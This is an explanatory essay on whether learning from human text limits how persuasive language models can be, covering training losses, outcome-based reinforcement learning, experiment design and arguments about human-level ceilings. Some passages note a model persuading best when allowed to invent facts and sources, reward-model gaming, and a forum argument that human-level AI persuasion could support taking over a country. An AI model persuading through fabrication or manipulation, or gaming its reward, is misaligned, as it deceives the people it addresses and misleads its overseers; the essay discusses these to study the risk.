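# Does learning from human text limit how persuasive language models can be?

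## How language models are trained and how persuasion is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text after training on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. Some therefore expect models to become about as persuasive as humans and then stop improving. Others expect later stages of training, which can reward a model for changing minds, to make models more persuasive than that. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, say that models may never improve on the best messages people can write, but also that training on rewards may find ways to persuade that no person has found. Judging between these views requires knowing what each stage of training rewards and what researchers mean by "as persuasive as a human".

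### From predicting text to rewarding results

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates this with the phrase "The quick brown fox". Training should make "jumps" the most probable next token of the roughly 32,000 in the model's vocabulary. Once "jumps" is added to the phrase, the target becomes "over", and so on through the text.

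Developers measure the model's errors with a loss, a number that training pushes down. For a text of T tokens, the loss in Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, comes to

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came at position t, $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to that token after seeing everything before it. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 pays a penalty of 0.69. One that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6.

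The only way to lower this loss is to agree better with the text. As *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) explains, minimising it amounts to closing the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines those probabilities for a given body of text by simple counting: the number of times a string occurs with a certain next token, divided by the number of times the string occurs at all. Suppose the words "Would you consider" appear 100 times in a collection of fundraising letters and "donating" follows in 30 of them. The best prediction for "donating" is then 0.30. Whether any of those 30 letters brought in money makes no difference to the loss. (Most long strings occur only once, so a real model has to generalise from similar passages instead of looking up counts.)

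A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably respond to what a user asks. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, received the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Developers therefore put models through post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining.

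Supervised fine-tuning, usually the earliest part of post-training, trains the model to copy selected example dialogues, using the same loss as pretraining. For persuasion, the examples could be conversations that persuaded people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier round of their experiments. This kind of imitation is slightly unusual because language models had written the persuading side of those dialogues. The researchers chose the examples based on the results of the conversations, but during training the loss measured only how well the model predicted each token in the examples.

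Reinforcement learning (RL) does away with the example. The model writes a reply of its own, the reply receives a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A charity might score each reply by the pence that the listener went on to give. The quantity to raise is the average score of the model's own replies,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

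where x is the conversation so far, y is a reply drawn from the model and r is the score. Human text does not appear in this formula. It still matters a great deal, since pretraining on human text determines which replies the model is likely to try.

Collecting a real listener's reaction to every trial reply would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a reply will do. The common kind learns from pairs of replies in which a rater has marked the better one. It gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one reply to the other. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by one, the higher-scoring reply has about a 73% chance. A listener can like a reply without changing their opinion, so a reward model that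 predicts which replies people like doesn't necessarily predict which ones persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict opinion change. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to estimate, from the dialogue so far, how persuasive the outcome would be. Any such estimate only approximates the real effect on a listener, and Lambert warns that a language model trained heavily to increase its reward may learn replies that score highly but do little else.

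A reward model can also be used without further training the model that writes the replies. In best-of-k selection, the language model generates k candidate replies, and the system sends the one that the reward model predicts will score highest. Hackenburg and colleagues used 12 candidates per turn in one of their 2025 experiments and 20 in another.

Outcome training covers methods that optimise for the result of a conversation, either by updating the model or by selecting among its replies. Suppose that 90 of every 100 fundraising letters in the training text open with a story about one child, while the other 10 open with the price of a vaccine and raise twice as much per letter. A model that copies these letters, without being told which kind to write, will open with the child nine times in ten. Training on donations would make it use the vaccine opening more often. It would equally favour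 an opening that nobody had ever written, if the model happened to produce it during training and it brought in donations.

Researchers disagree about how much this freedom adds in practice. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data* takes the view that common post-training mostly makes a useful answer more likely on the first attempt, and does not fundamentally expand the model's reasoning ability. Lambert similarly thinks post-training draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, but he expects this to hold only for lighter post-training. In DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, RL took about 5% as much computing time as pretraining, and RL's share has grown in later models. Both sides argue mainly from mathematics and reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer. A program can't check in the same way whether someone has changed their mind, so the evidence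 applies only loosely to persuasion.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most recent studies use the same design. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk with a model that argued for the statement or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

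Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, both in their opinions and in how easily they change them. The control group accounts for the fact that people give slightly different answers when they are asked the same question twice, whatever happens in between.

To compare a model with people, researchers add human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a platform that matched each participant on arrival with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human, and they disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from pasting in AI-written text.

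In an invented example, three groups of 100 people rate the statement "The town should close its high street to cars", and each group's initial average rating is 40.

| Group | Before | After | Change | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (neutral chat) | 40 | 42 | +2 | – |
| Human persuader | 40 | 49 | +9 | 7 points |
| AI persuader | 40 | 53 | +13 | 11 points |

The AI's advantage over the human is 4 points. An effect of 11 points is an average. Everyone may have moved by 11 points, or 22% of the group may have moved by 50 points while the rest did not move, so the effect does not mean that 11% of the group changed sides.

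A sample of 100 people per group would also be too small to establish the 4-point advantage. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, which includes zero. With 1,000 people per group, it narrows to between 2.2 and 5.8. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each class of human persuader in their 2026 study.

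Older studies used simpler designs. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), a study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, people rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and opinions hardly changed. This control catches careless answering, but it is weaker than a control group on the same issue, because opinions about a contested policy may drift in a way that beliefs about plain facts do not.

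Using models instead of people as listeners would save money, but the evidence on whether their judgments match is mixed. When Anthropic had models judge the arguments, their scores matched human judgments poorly. Jones and Bergen cite a more encouraging result from Khan and colleagues, whose model judges agreed fairly well with people about which arguments were persuasive. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) treats simulated listeners as useful for detecting persuasive behaviour in a model but not for measuring its effect, which depends on who the listener is and what they already thought. That seems right for testing whether a model is more persuasive than people, because simulated listeners also learned from human text and may be persuaded by an argument that would not persuade a person.

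### What "human level" can mean

Anthropic concluded in 2024 that its best model at the time was roughly as persuasive as humans, based on a comparison with study participants who had no formal training in persuasion and wrote for the chance of a bonus. That is a legitimate but low standard. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is useful partly because it used several standards.

The researchers recruited 132 online workers from a sample representative of the UK to represent the average layperson. To find the most persuasive laypeople, they ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. Their trained experts included 56 debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition, and professional fundraisers from a British firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In text chat,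 the models were more persuasive than the average of each group.

A group average can hide one exceptionally persuasive person, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each person. The 132 laypeople held about eight conversations each. With the same 20-point scatter as before, eight conversations give a person's average only to within about 7 points either way. Even if all 132 were equally skilled, the luckiest would appear to beat the group's average by about 18 points. Researchers deal with this by pulling each estimate towards the group average, more strongly when it is based on fewer conversations. The figure for the best person in such a study is therefore a statistical estimate, and it covers only the people who took part, who probably did not include the most persuasive person alive.

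Another way to measure a model's persuasiveness is to compare it with a person given the same time and number of words. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds over each. The unrestricted models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. A model could therefore win by fitting more into the conversation, even if it chose its words no better than a debater. To address this, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

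The yardsticks can disagree about one and the same system, as these invented effects show.

| Yardstick | Human effect | AI effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average layperson | 4 | 10 |
| Best of many laypeople | 7 | 10 |
| Trained experts | 8 | 10 |
| Best single person | 12 | 10 |
| Trained experts, with the AI held to their time and word count | 8 | 7 |

This AI is much more persuasive than the average person and more persuasive than the experts, but less persuasive than the best individual. Word for word, it is slightly less persuasive than the experts. The unrestricted figures are more useful for predicting what happens when a campaign deploys it, because no campaign will slow it down to make the contest fair. The comparison at equal length and speed is more useful for judging whether a model can learn to persuade better than the people it learned from, which is part of the dispute about training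 text. That comparison is still imperfect, because a model may do badly under a word limit it wasn't trained for, and human persuaders outside the laboratory can paste in material they prepared earlier.

### Persuasion, manipulation and negotiation

Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could, in principle, resist. This definition excludes coercion but includes both rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Deception is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. In practice, these categories can be hard to separate. For example, a persuader who states only facts but selects them to mislead falls somewhere between rational persuasion and manipulation.

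The standard experiment does not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so an effect of 11 points could come from sound statistics or invented ones. In Anthropic's study, the most persuasive of four prompts was the one that allowed the model to make up facts and sources. A model that outperforms people on the 0–100 scale may therefore not be better than them at honest argument.

Negotiation is a different task from persuasion. Two parties with partly opposed interests settle on terms, and each is judged by the value of the deal they get. A seller can get a better price for a car without changing the buyer's opinion of it, for instance by hiding how badly she needs the money. Persuasion and deception often help, but the score is the price rather than anyone's stated agreement. A program can compute that score without asking a listener anything, which makes negotiation convenient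 for outcome training.

A shift in stated opinion is only one measure of persuasive skill. Researchers can also check months later whether the shift has lasted, or observe what people do. In one of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to Save the Children after talking to a fundraiser or an AI. Earlier work by members of the same group found that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. It also found that conversations dense with information, which are effective at shifting opinions, are less effective at getting people to act.

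## The argument that imitation holds persuasion to human level

The case for an imitation limit, an upper bound on a model's persuasive skill somewhere near human level, starts from the pretraining loss and adds three further claims:

1. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives every continuation the probability that it has in human text.
2. A model that matches human text in this way persuades, on average, as well as the people whose text it matches in the same context.
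3. Human text records what people said but seldom whether it worked, so a model can hardly learn from it which words persuade.
4. Post-training changes a model's manner more than its skill.

If all four premises hold, a language model's persuasive skill stays near the human level. Premise 1 is a theorem, and premise 2 is close to one. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4, and about what "near the human level" means in the conclusion.

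### What the loss rewards

Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's distribution. The model's average loss on human text splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

This follows from writing −log q(x) as −log p(x) + log(p(x)/q(x)) and averaging both terms over human text. The entropy measures how unpredictable human writing is, and no model can reduce it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing the model closer to human text.

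In the fundraising letters, "donating" follows "Would you consider" 30% of the time. If all other continuations are treated as one alternative with the remaining 70%, the entropy is 0.61. A model that gives "donating" a probability of 0.30 has an average loss equal to that entropy. A model that gives it 0.90 has an average loss of 1.64, and the extra 1.03 is the KL divergence. If "donating" raised far more money than anything else a writer could put there, the second model would be the better fundraiser, but pretraining would still push its probability back towards 0.30.

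Premise 2 follows if the effect of a message depends only on its words and on who reads it. If e(y) is the number of points by which message y shifts a reader's opinion, then the model's average effect in context x is the sum of q(y|x)e(y) over all messages, which equals the human average whenever q and p are the same. The premise does not cover persuasion outside text, such as through a familiar face or a tone of voice, which makes up much of human persuasion.

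A model that matches what people write in the same context will argue differently depending on its prompt. It will argue like commenters if the prompt looks like the start of a quarrel under a news story, and more like a barrister if the prompt looks like a barrister's closing speech. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, defines imitation learning as learning how to act by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, together called the expert. Pretraining is an unusual case because its "expert" is everyone whose writing ended up in the collection, proficient or not.

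### A toy example

Suppose that three groups of people wrote all the persuasive text in a model's training data.

| Group | Share of the text | Average shift in readers' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak persuaders | 60% | 2 points |
| Middling persuaders | 30% | 5 points |
| Strong persuaders | 10% | 12 points |

A model that imitates this text as it stands will write like a weak persuader six times in ten, and its average effect is

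$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 12 = 3.9 \text{ points.}$$

If a prompt or later training leads the model to imitate only the strong persuaders, the effect rises to 12 points. Imitation alone can't raise it further, because the effect of imitating any mixture of the three groups is a weighted average of 2, 5 and 12, which can't exceed 12.

A model at 12 points would be about three times as persuasive as plain imitation, which reaches 3.9. It would be more persuasive than whoever wrote 90% of its training text, but it would still only be doing what some people had done before.

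### Three limits that share a name

People who speak of a human ceiling on AI persuasion may mean any of three things, and each requires different premises.

| Limit | Claim | Value in the toy example | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit | The model persuades about as well as the typical writer in that context | 3.9 | Premises 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Best-human limit | The model never persuades better than the best people in its data | 12 | Premises 1 and 2, and a weak form of premise 4 |
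| Tactic limit | The model uses no kind of tactic that people have not already used | None | Premise 1, the weak form of premise 4, and the claim that models only recombine what they have seen |

The weak form of premise 4 lets post-training choose freely among the ways of arguing found in human text, as long as it adds no new ones. This is enough to support the best-human limit, which doesn't depend on premise 3. Even if every message in the data were labelled with the number of people it had persuaded, a model that copied the most effective messages would still reach only 12. The average limit is much more fragile, because it fails as soon as anything, such as a prompt, a label in the data or a round of post-training, tilts the model towards the better persuaders.

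The tactic limit does not cap how skillfully a model uses familiar tactics. A model might use only statistics, flattery and personal stories, all old tactics, and still be more persuasive than any living person because it never forgets a relevant statistic. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, Barnes guesses that persuading most people takes fairly standard tactics, some rhetorical flourish, and a show of empathy and shared group membership. If that is right, limiting a model to familiar tactics would make it only slightly less persuasive.

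Some writers defend the tactic limit as a general fact about language models. They argue that a model of any size can only interpolate, or fill in between examples it has seen. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tested this claim with a task on which interpolation provably scores 0%. A small two-layer model with the transformer design that language models use scored up to 100%. This removes one reason to believe in a tactic limit, the claim that the design makes anything new impossible, but it doesn't show that a model trained on human text would find a new way to persuade. According to the paper, transformers often do interpolate when interpolation works, and it probably works very well for predicting how people argue.

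How persuasive a model could be under the best-human limit depends on who the best humans are. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, cites Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as proof that human-level influence can be enough to take over a country, and suggests that an AI could back several ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. The historical cases are weak evidence about persuasion alone, since all three men also had armed force and a national crisis to help them. Still, they are a fair reason not to assume that a model no more persuasive than the best human would be harmless.

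Barnes also considers the most charismatic humans, given plenty of time with a person and data about them, but treats their success as a lower bound on what persuasion can achieve. This does not strictly contradict the best-human limit, because Barnes asks how far a listener can be persuaded by any means, while the limit concerns what a model can learn by matching text.

### Text that records whether it worked

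Premise 3 fairly describes most writing. A campaign leaflet, for example, does not include the number of votes it won. *Large Content And Behavior Models* (2023) makes this point using Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's three levels of communication: whether the symbols arrive intact, whether the receiver understands the meaning, and whether the message has the intended effect. According to the paper, language models have made some progress on meaning, but modern communication systems largely do not address the effect on the receiver.

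The researchers supplied the missing information by adding records of what receivers did, such as shares, likes, clicks and purchases, to the training text next to the content that prompted them. The resulting models understood content about as well as ordinary language models and could also predict receivers' behaviour. A like or a click is a poor measure of a changed opinion, but the work shows that premise 3 describes how developers usually assemble data, and that they can choose to do it differently.

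Some ordinary text records whether an argument persuaded someone. On Change My View, a Reddit forum, users post opinions and invite others to argue against them. If a comment changes the user's mind, the user awards it a "delta", which appears in the thread. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) used arguments from this forum to test whether a computer can predict which ones will succeed. A language model rated each argument on qualities such as how interesting and shareable it was, and a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, used the ratings to predict success. The study concludes that language models can be effective tools for this purpose, and the ratings that mattered most were consistent with earlier research on persuasion. Successful arguments therefore differ from unsuccessful ones in ways that a language model can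 detect. But the random forest was trained on the recorded outcomes to weigh the ratings, so the result does not show that the language model could have predicted success on its own.

The toy example gives a sense of how much such records could help. Suppose the three groups write 1,000 comments on the forum, and the chance that a comment wins a delta is 2% for weak persuaders, 5% for middling ones and 12% for strong ones. The 600 weak comments win 12 deltas, the 300 middling comments win 15, and the 100 strong comments win 12. A model that imitated only the writers of the 39 winning comments would have an average effect of

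$$\frac{12 \times 2 + 15 \times 5 + 12 \times 12}{39} \approx 6.2 \text{ points.}$$

This is well above 3.9 but well below 12, because a single delta is only weak evidence of how persuasive its winner is. Imitating people who had written only two comments and won a delta with each would give about 8.9 points. Choosing people with longer records of success would bring the figure closer to 12 but never past it. Outcome records of this kind therefore let a model that imitates people exceed the human average, but not the best human.

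The delta also comes after the comment, which creates a practical obstacle. A model trained to predict the thread in order learns to predict whether a finished comment will earn a delta, which is a slightly different skill from writing one that will. To get persuasive comments from the model, a developer can place the delta before the comment in the training text and then prompt for a comment that has one. Alternatively, the developer can use best-of-k selection, generating several comments and keeping the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of a delta.

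It is uncertain how far lessons from one forum extend to other listeners. People who post on Change My View have asked for counterarguments. One reader, in the discussion under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, suspects that they expect careful analogies and well-researched debate, and that success with them has little to do with raw persuasive power. Success also depends on the strength of the case, since even a mediocre persuader may win a delta when the original opinion is easy to refute. A model that learned from such records would partly learn which side to argue, but persuaders often can't choose their side.

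Developers who find the existing records too limited can collect their own. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who would then report their opinions. According to Barnes, the main drawback is that these reports are short-term and don't always match what people believe.

### Whether later training adds skill

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the most developed defence of something like premise 4. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he asks why a language model produces an output that forms part of a skilful plan. He attributes 99% of the explanation to the fact that "blah is a thing that humans would output under similar circumstances", where "blah" stands for the output, and the other 1% to post-training. He describes post-training as "privileging some pretrained behavioral patterns over other pretrained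 behavioral patterns", rather than building new patterns from scratch.

To explain the 99%, Byrnes gives a partly made-up example about a difficult mathematical proof. Before any training, the model would produce the correct proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and RL on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore doubles the probability about 156 times, and all later training doubles it about 8 more times. Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the doublings, a little less than Byrnes's round figure.

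The number of doublings is a poor measure of usefulness, however. A student who solves a problem 30% of the time is more skilled, in the everyday sense, than one who solves it once in a thousand attempts. In the toy example, the model starts out writing like the strong persuaders 10% of the time. Raising that to 100% in post-training would add only about 3.3 doublings but would triple the model's persuasive effect. So even if Byrnes is right about where the patterns come from, post-training could raise a model's average skill a great deal. His account supports the weak form of premise 4, and with it the best-human and tactic limits, but it doesn't support the average limit.

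Gausen reports that certain post-training methods made small, open models as persuasive as frontier models, the most capable ones available. This is some direct evidence that post-training affects more than manner, since otherwise the small models should have remained less persuasive. The result is still compatible with the best-human limit, because the methods may have brought out ways of arguing that the small models had already learned from text.

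Byrnes does not expect his rule of thumb to hold for every future model. He writes that it might fail if developers scale up RL on checkable problems far enough, and a reader of his later essay objected that RL's share of training is already growing. That essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), argues that either language models will keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and so never discover anything far beyond what people have already written, or someone will change them so that they search for whatever achieves a goal. Byrnes expects such a search, in language models or in some other kind of AI, to go arbitrarily far beyond human data, and he means the essay as a warning about systems that search this way.

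The limit Byrnes has in mind is closest to the tactic limit, and it concerns large-scale invention. In the discussion under the essay, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have built new sciences as humanity did. He thinks language models as they exist today could not do this. He also says that current models capture deep and wide knowledge, and he rejects the view that they merely parrot text. The thought experiment does not imply that a model would lose an argument to a good salesman, because good salesmen persuade people without inventing new sciences.

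Silver and Sutton (2025) take a similar view of imitation in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, though they advocate RL. They write that imitating humans reproduces many abilities to a competent level, but that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks. They name mathematics, coding and science, where new theorems and discoveries go beyond what people have written down. Their reasoning applies to persuasion only if there are persuasive methods that nobody has found yet.

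Silver and Sutton also identify a second ceiling, in post-training. When a human expert scores an AI's output by how good it looks, the system can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. Suppose a charity pays experienced fundraisers to pick the better of two letters. Training on their choices will favour what fundraisers believe works, and if they are wrong about long letters, the model will learn the same mistake. Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on the consequences of an action instead. People can still supply these rewards, as when someone reports how a cake tasted after eating it, rather than judging the recipe. For persuasion, the reward would depend on how the listener's opinion changes or how much money the listener gives. Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible for post-training on experts' opinions than for outcome training.

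A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guesses that superhuman mathematics and programming will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, for reasons that have little to do with training text. One is that evolution has already heavily optimised the human mind for persuading others, which sets a high standard to beat. Another is that a program can check a proof, whereas feedback on persuasion is slow. The commenter thinks that RL could improve persuasion, and admits that models' existing successes count against the forecast.

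*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. This does not support the imitation limit, because a model could be safe in that sense and still be more persuasive than anyone alive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) dismisses the hope that imitation would keep an AI's abilities at a human level, on the grounds that developers train models on almost everything people have written, rather than to imitate a single human.

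## Why predicting human text may yield more than typical human skill

A model that matches human text persuades about as well as the people who wrote it in the same context. But Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that matching the text may require the model to learn more than the writers knew, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it.

### Prediction against imitation

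One of Yudkowsky's examples shows that a predictor may need more ability than the writer did. It is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever wrote "2021, 43, 47" only had to multiply 43 by 47, but a model reading from left to right sees 2021 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage that either.

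Carefully edited text is a less extreme example of the same point. People draft and cut for hours or days, while a model has to predict each token of the finished version in a fixed number of computing steps. A charity's staff might spend two weeks on one fundraising letter. A model that learned to match such letters could write at that standard in the middle of a live conversation, which no fundraiser can do, even if none of its sentences were better than the staff's best.

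Yudkowsky's third example is a model that lowers its loss by predicting which errors a writer will make. He compares it to an actress playing that writer. If she correctly guesses and performs the errors, she isn't necessarily as error-prone herself.

Some text on the internet also records things that no human skill produced. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a forum post, gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. People may have typed the moves, but a model could predict them well only by playing chess at Stockfish's level. The post claims only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule this out, not that a language model would learn to do it.

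The closest equivalent for persuasion is the listener's reply. Someone who posts an argument online doesn't yet know how readers will respond, but the training text often contains both the argument and the response. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning what persuades people, though perhaps not by much. In the toy example of the forum, 39 of 1,000 comments won a delta. A model that used only this overall rate to predict whether a comment wins a delta would have an average loss of 0.165. If it could also tell weak, middling and strong persuaders apart, its loss would be 0.155. If the comment is 200 tokens long, with an average loss of 2.5 per token, its total loss is 500, and the gain of 0.01 is about one part in 50,000 of that. A listener's written reply carries more information than a delta, so the real incentive is larger, but probably still small compared with the gain from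 learning grammar, facts and style.

Critics in the replies to Yudkowsky's post accepted its broad conclusion but disputed one step. He had written that predicting text is harder than being an actual human, so it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do. One reviewer answered that being human has no upper limit either, since a more intelligent person would be better at predicting events and achieving goals. Another critic argued that the lowest possible loss is little evidence of the loss a particular system will reach, which depends on its design and its limited resources. A harder task does not by itself produce a more capable system. For example, anyone who could predict lottery numbers would be rich, but that incentive has not made anyone able to do it.

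The reply in the same discussion is that the argument concerns the direction in which training pushes a model already at human level, and doesn't depend on the model reaching the lowest possible loss. If a better predictor would still make fewer errors, training keeps pushing the model to improve. This refutes the claim that models must stop at human level because humans wrote the data, but it doesn't show that any model will get further. The critic didn't dispute this weaker conclusion.

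Language models have long been better than people at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2024) compared the two on web text in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*. People did consistently worse than fairly small models such as GPT-2-large, both at guessing the next token and on perplexity, a measure of how much probability a predictor gives to the token that comes next. Yet GPT-2-large writes much worse than a competent adult. A comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* attributes to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, the general point that superhuman skill at predicting the next token does not imply an ability to generate long texts of the same quality. Superhuman prediction is therefore weak evidence of superhuman persuasion. Whether a model persuades better than the people it learned from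 depends on more specific mechanisms.

### Conditioning on skilled authors

To continue a text well, a model has to infer what kind of person is writing it. Its prediction can be written as a weighted mixture,

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

where $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a writer of type i would continue text x with y, and $P(i \mid x)$ is the probability that such a writer is at work, given the text so far. A prompt changes the weights.

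In the toy example, strong persuaders wrote 10% of the text and the model's average effect was 3.9 points. Suppose a user gives the model an opening paragraph that a strong persuader is 20 times as likely to write as anyone else. The weight on strong persuaders rises to 0.1 × 20 / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9), or about 69%. The model's average effect rises to 9.2 points, even though it is still only imitating human text.

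This mechanism carries over to persuasion if the prompt separates good persuaders from bad ones. A request for "a persuasive letter" may not, because bad persuaders also call their letters persuasive. Writers who call their own post the most convincing argument ever written may well be worse than average. A record of results, such as a delta, is a better guide to skill than a writer's own description.

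With the right prompt, a model might even produce better work than any in its training data. One commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* speculates that a model might continue the words "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively" with a valid proof, although nobody has yet proved the conjecture. A precedent outside language is Decision Transformer, an earlier system that learned from sequences of actions labelled with how well they had turned out. According to *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the system's developers could then ask for a better result than any in the training data and get one.

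A charity could try this by labelling letters with the amount each had raised, then asking a model for one that would raise more than any of them. This would work only if the differences between a £1,000 letter and a £5,000 letter continued in the same direction up to £10,000, and they might not. For example, if shorter letters had raised more, shortening them further would eventually leave too little text to persuade anyone.

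### Pooling knowledge that no single person holds

A model can also combine the strengths of people who know about different things. Suppose a doctor shifts readers by 10 points when she writes about vaccines but by 2 when she writes about taxes, and an economist does the reverse. If the doctor wrote 90% of the text on vaccines and the economist wrote 90% on taxes, a model that imitates this text would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points on each topic. This is slightly less than the specialist's 10 points on that topic, but much more than the 6 points each person averages across the two. The best-human limit therefore holds within each topic but not across topics.

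Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a condition that two writers a and b must satisfy for a model to outperform both in this way:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x$ is how well a writer does on topic x, and g is the writer's share of the text on that topic. In other words, people must tend to write more about what they are better at. For the doctor and the economist, the expression is 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. If the economist had instead written 90% of the text on vaccines and the doctor 90% on taxes, the expression would be −6.4, and the model would average only 2.8 points.

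Abreu and colleagues tested this with facts about an invented world. They divided the facts into 5,000 areas and created simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of them and were wrong about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the experts' writings. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, the model answered almost every question correctly. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more often about areas they didn't know.

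Joining facts from different experts was harder. For example, one expert might know the town where a woman was born, another might know the river that runs through that town, and the model has to name the river that runs through her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of combinations that a single expert could make. On combinations that no single expert could make, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which words tend to occur together. More varied phrasing in the training text raised its accuracy to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, here the town, it was right more than 60% of the time.

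Pooling many people's knowledge helps with an argument built on facts. A resident who doubts a plan to close the high street to cars might ask about bus times, shop takings and ambulance access. Few people could answer all three questions well, but the answers may all be in a model's training text. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between dxu and habryka, habryka predicts that a model trained on human text would memorise vastly more facts than anyone alive. This would also help explain why AI persuaders fit so many claims into their arguments.

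Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts wrote most about what they knew. It is less clear how far this condition holds for persuasion, since the people who post most often about vaccines are not necessarily the most convincing on the subject. A model that weighted writers by how much they wrote might pick up the habits of people who post a lot but persuade nobody. Pooling also adds little when a listener's decision depends on trust in a particular person or on a long friendship, because facts can't replace either.

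### Averaging out individual errors

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asks whether language models could write "superhumanly-persuasive prose" and derives five ways an imitator could outperform people. The first is by averaging out noise. Different people answer the same question differently, so a model that consistently gives the average answer can do better than they do.

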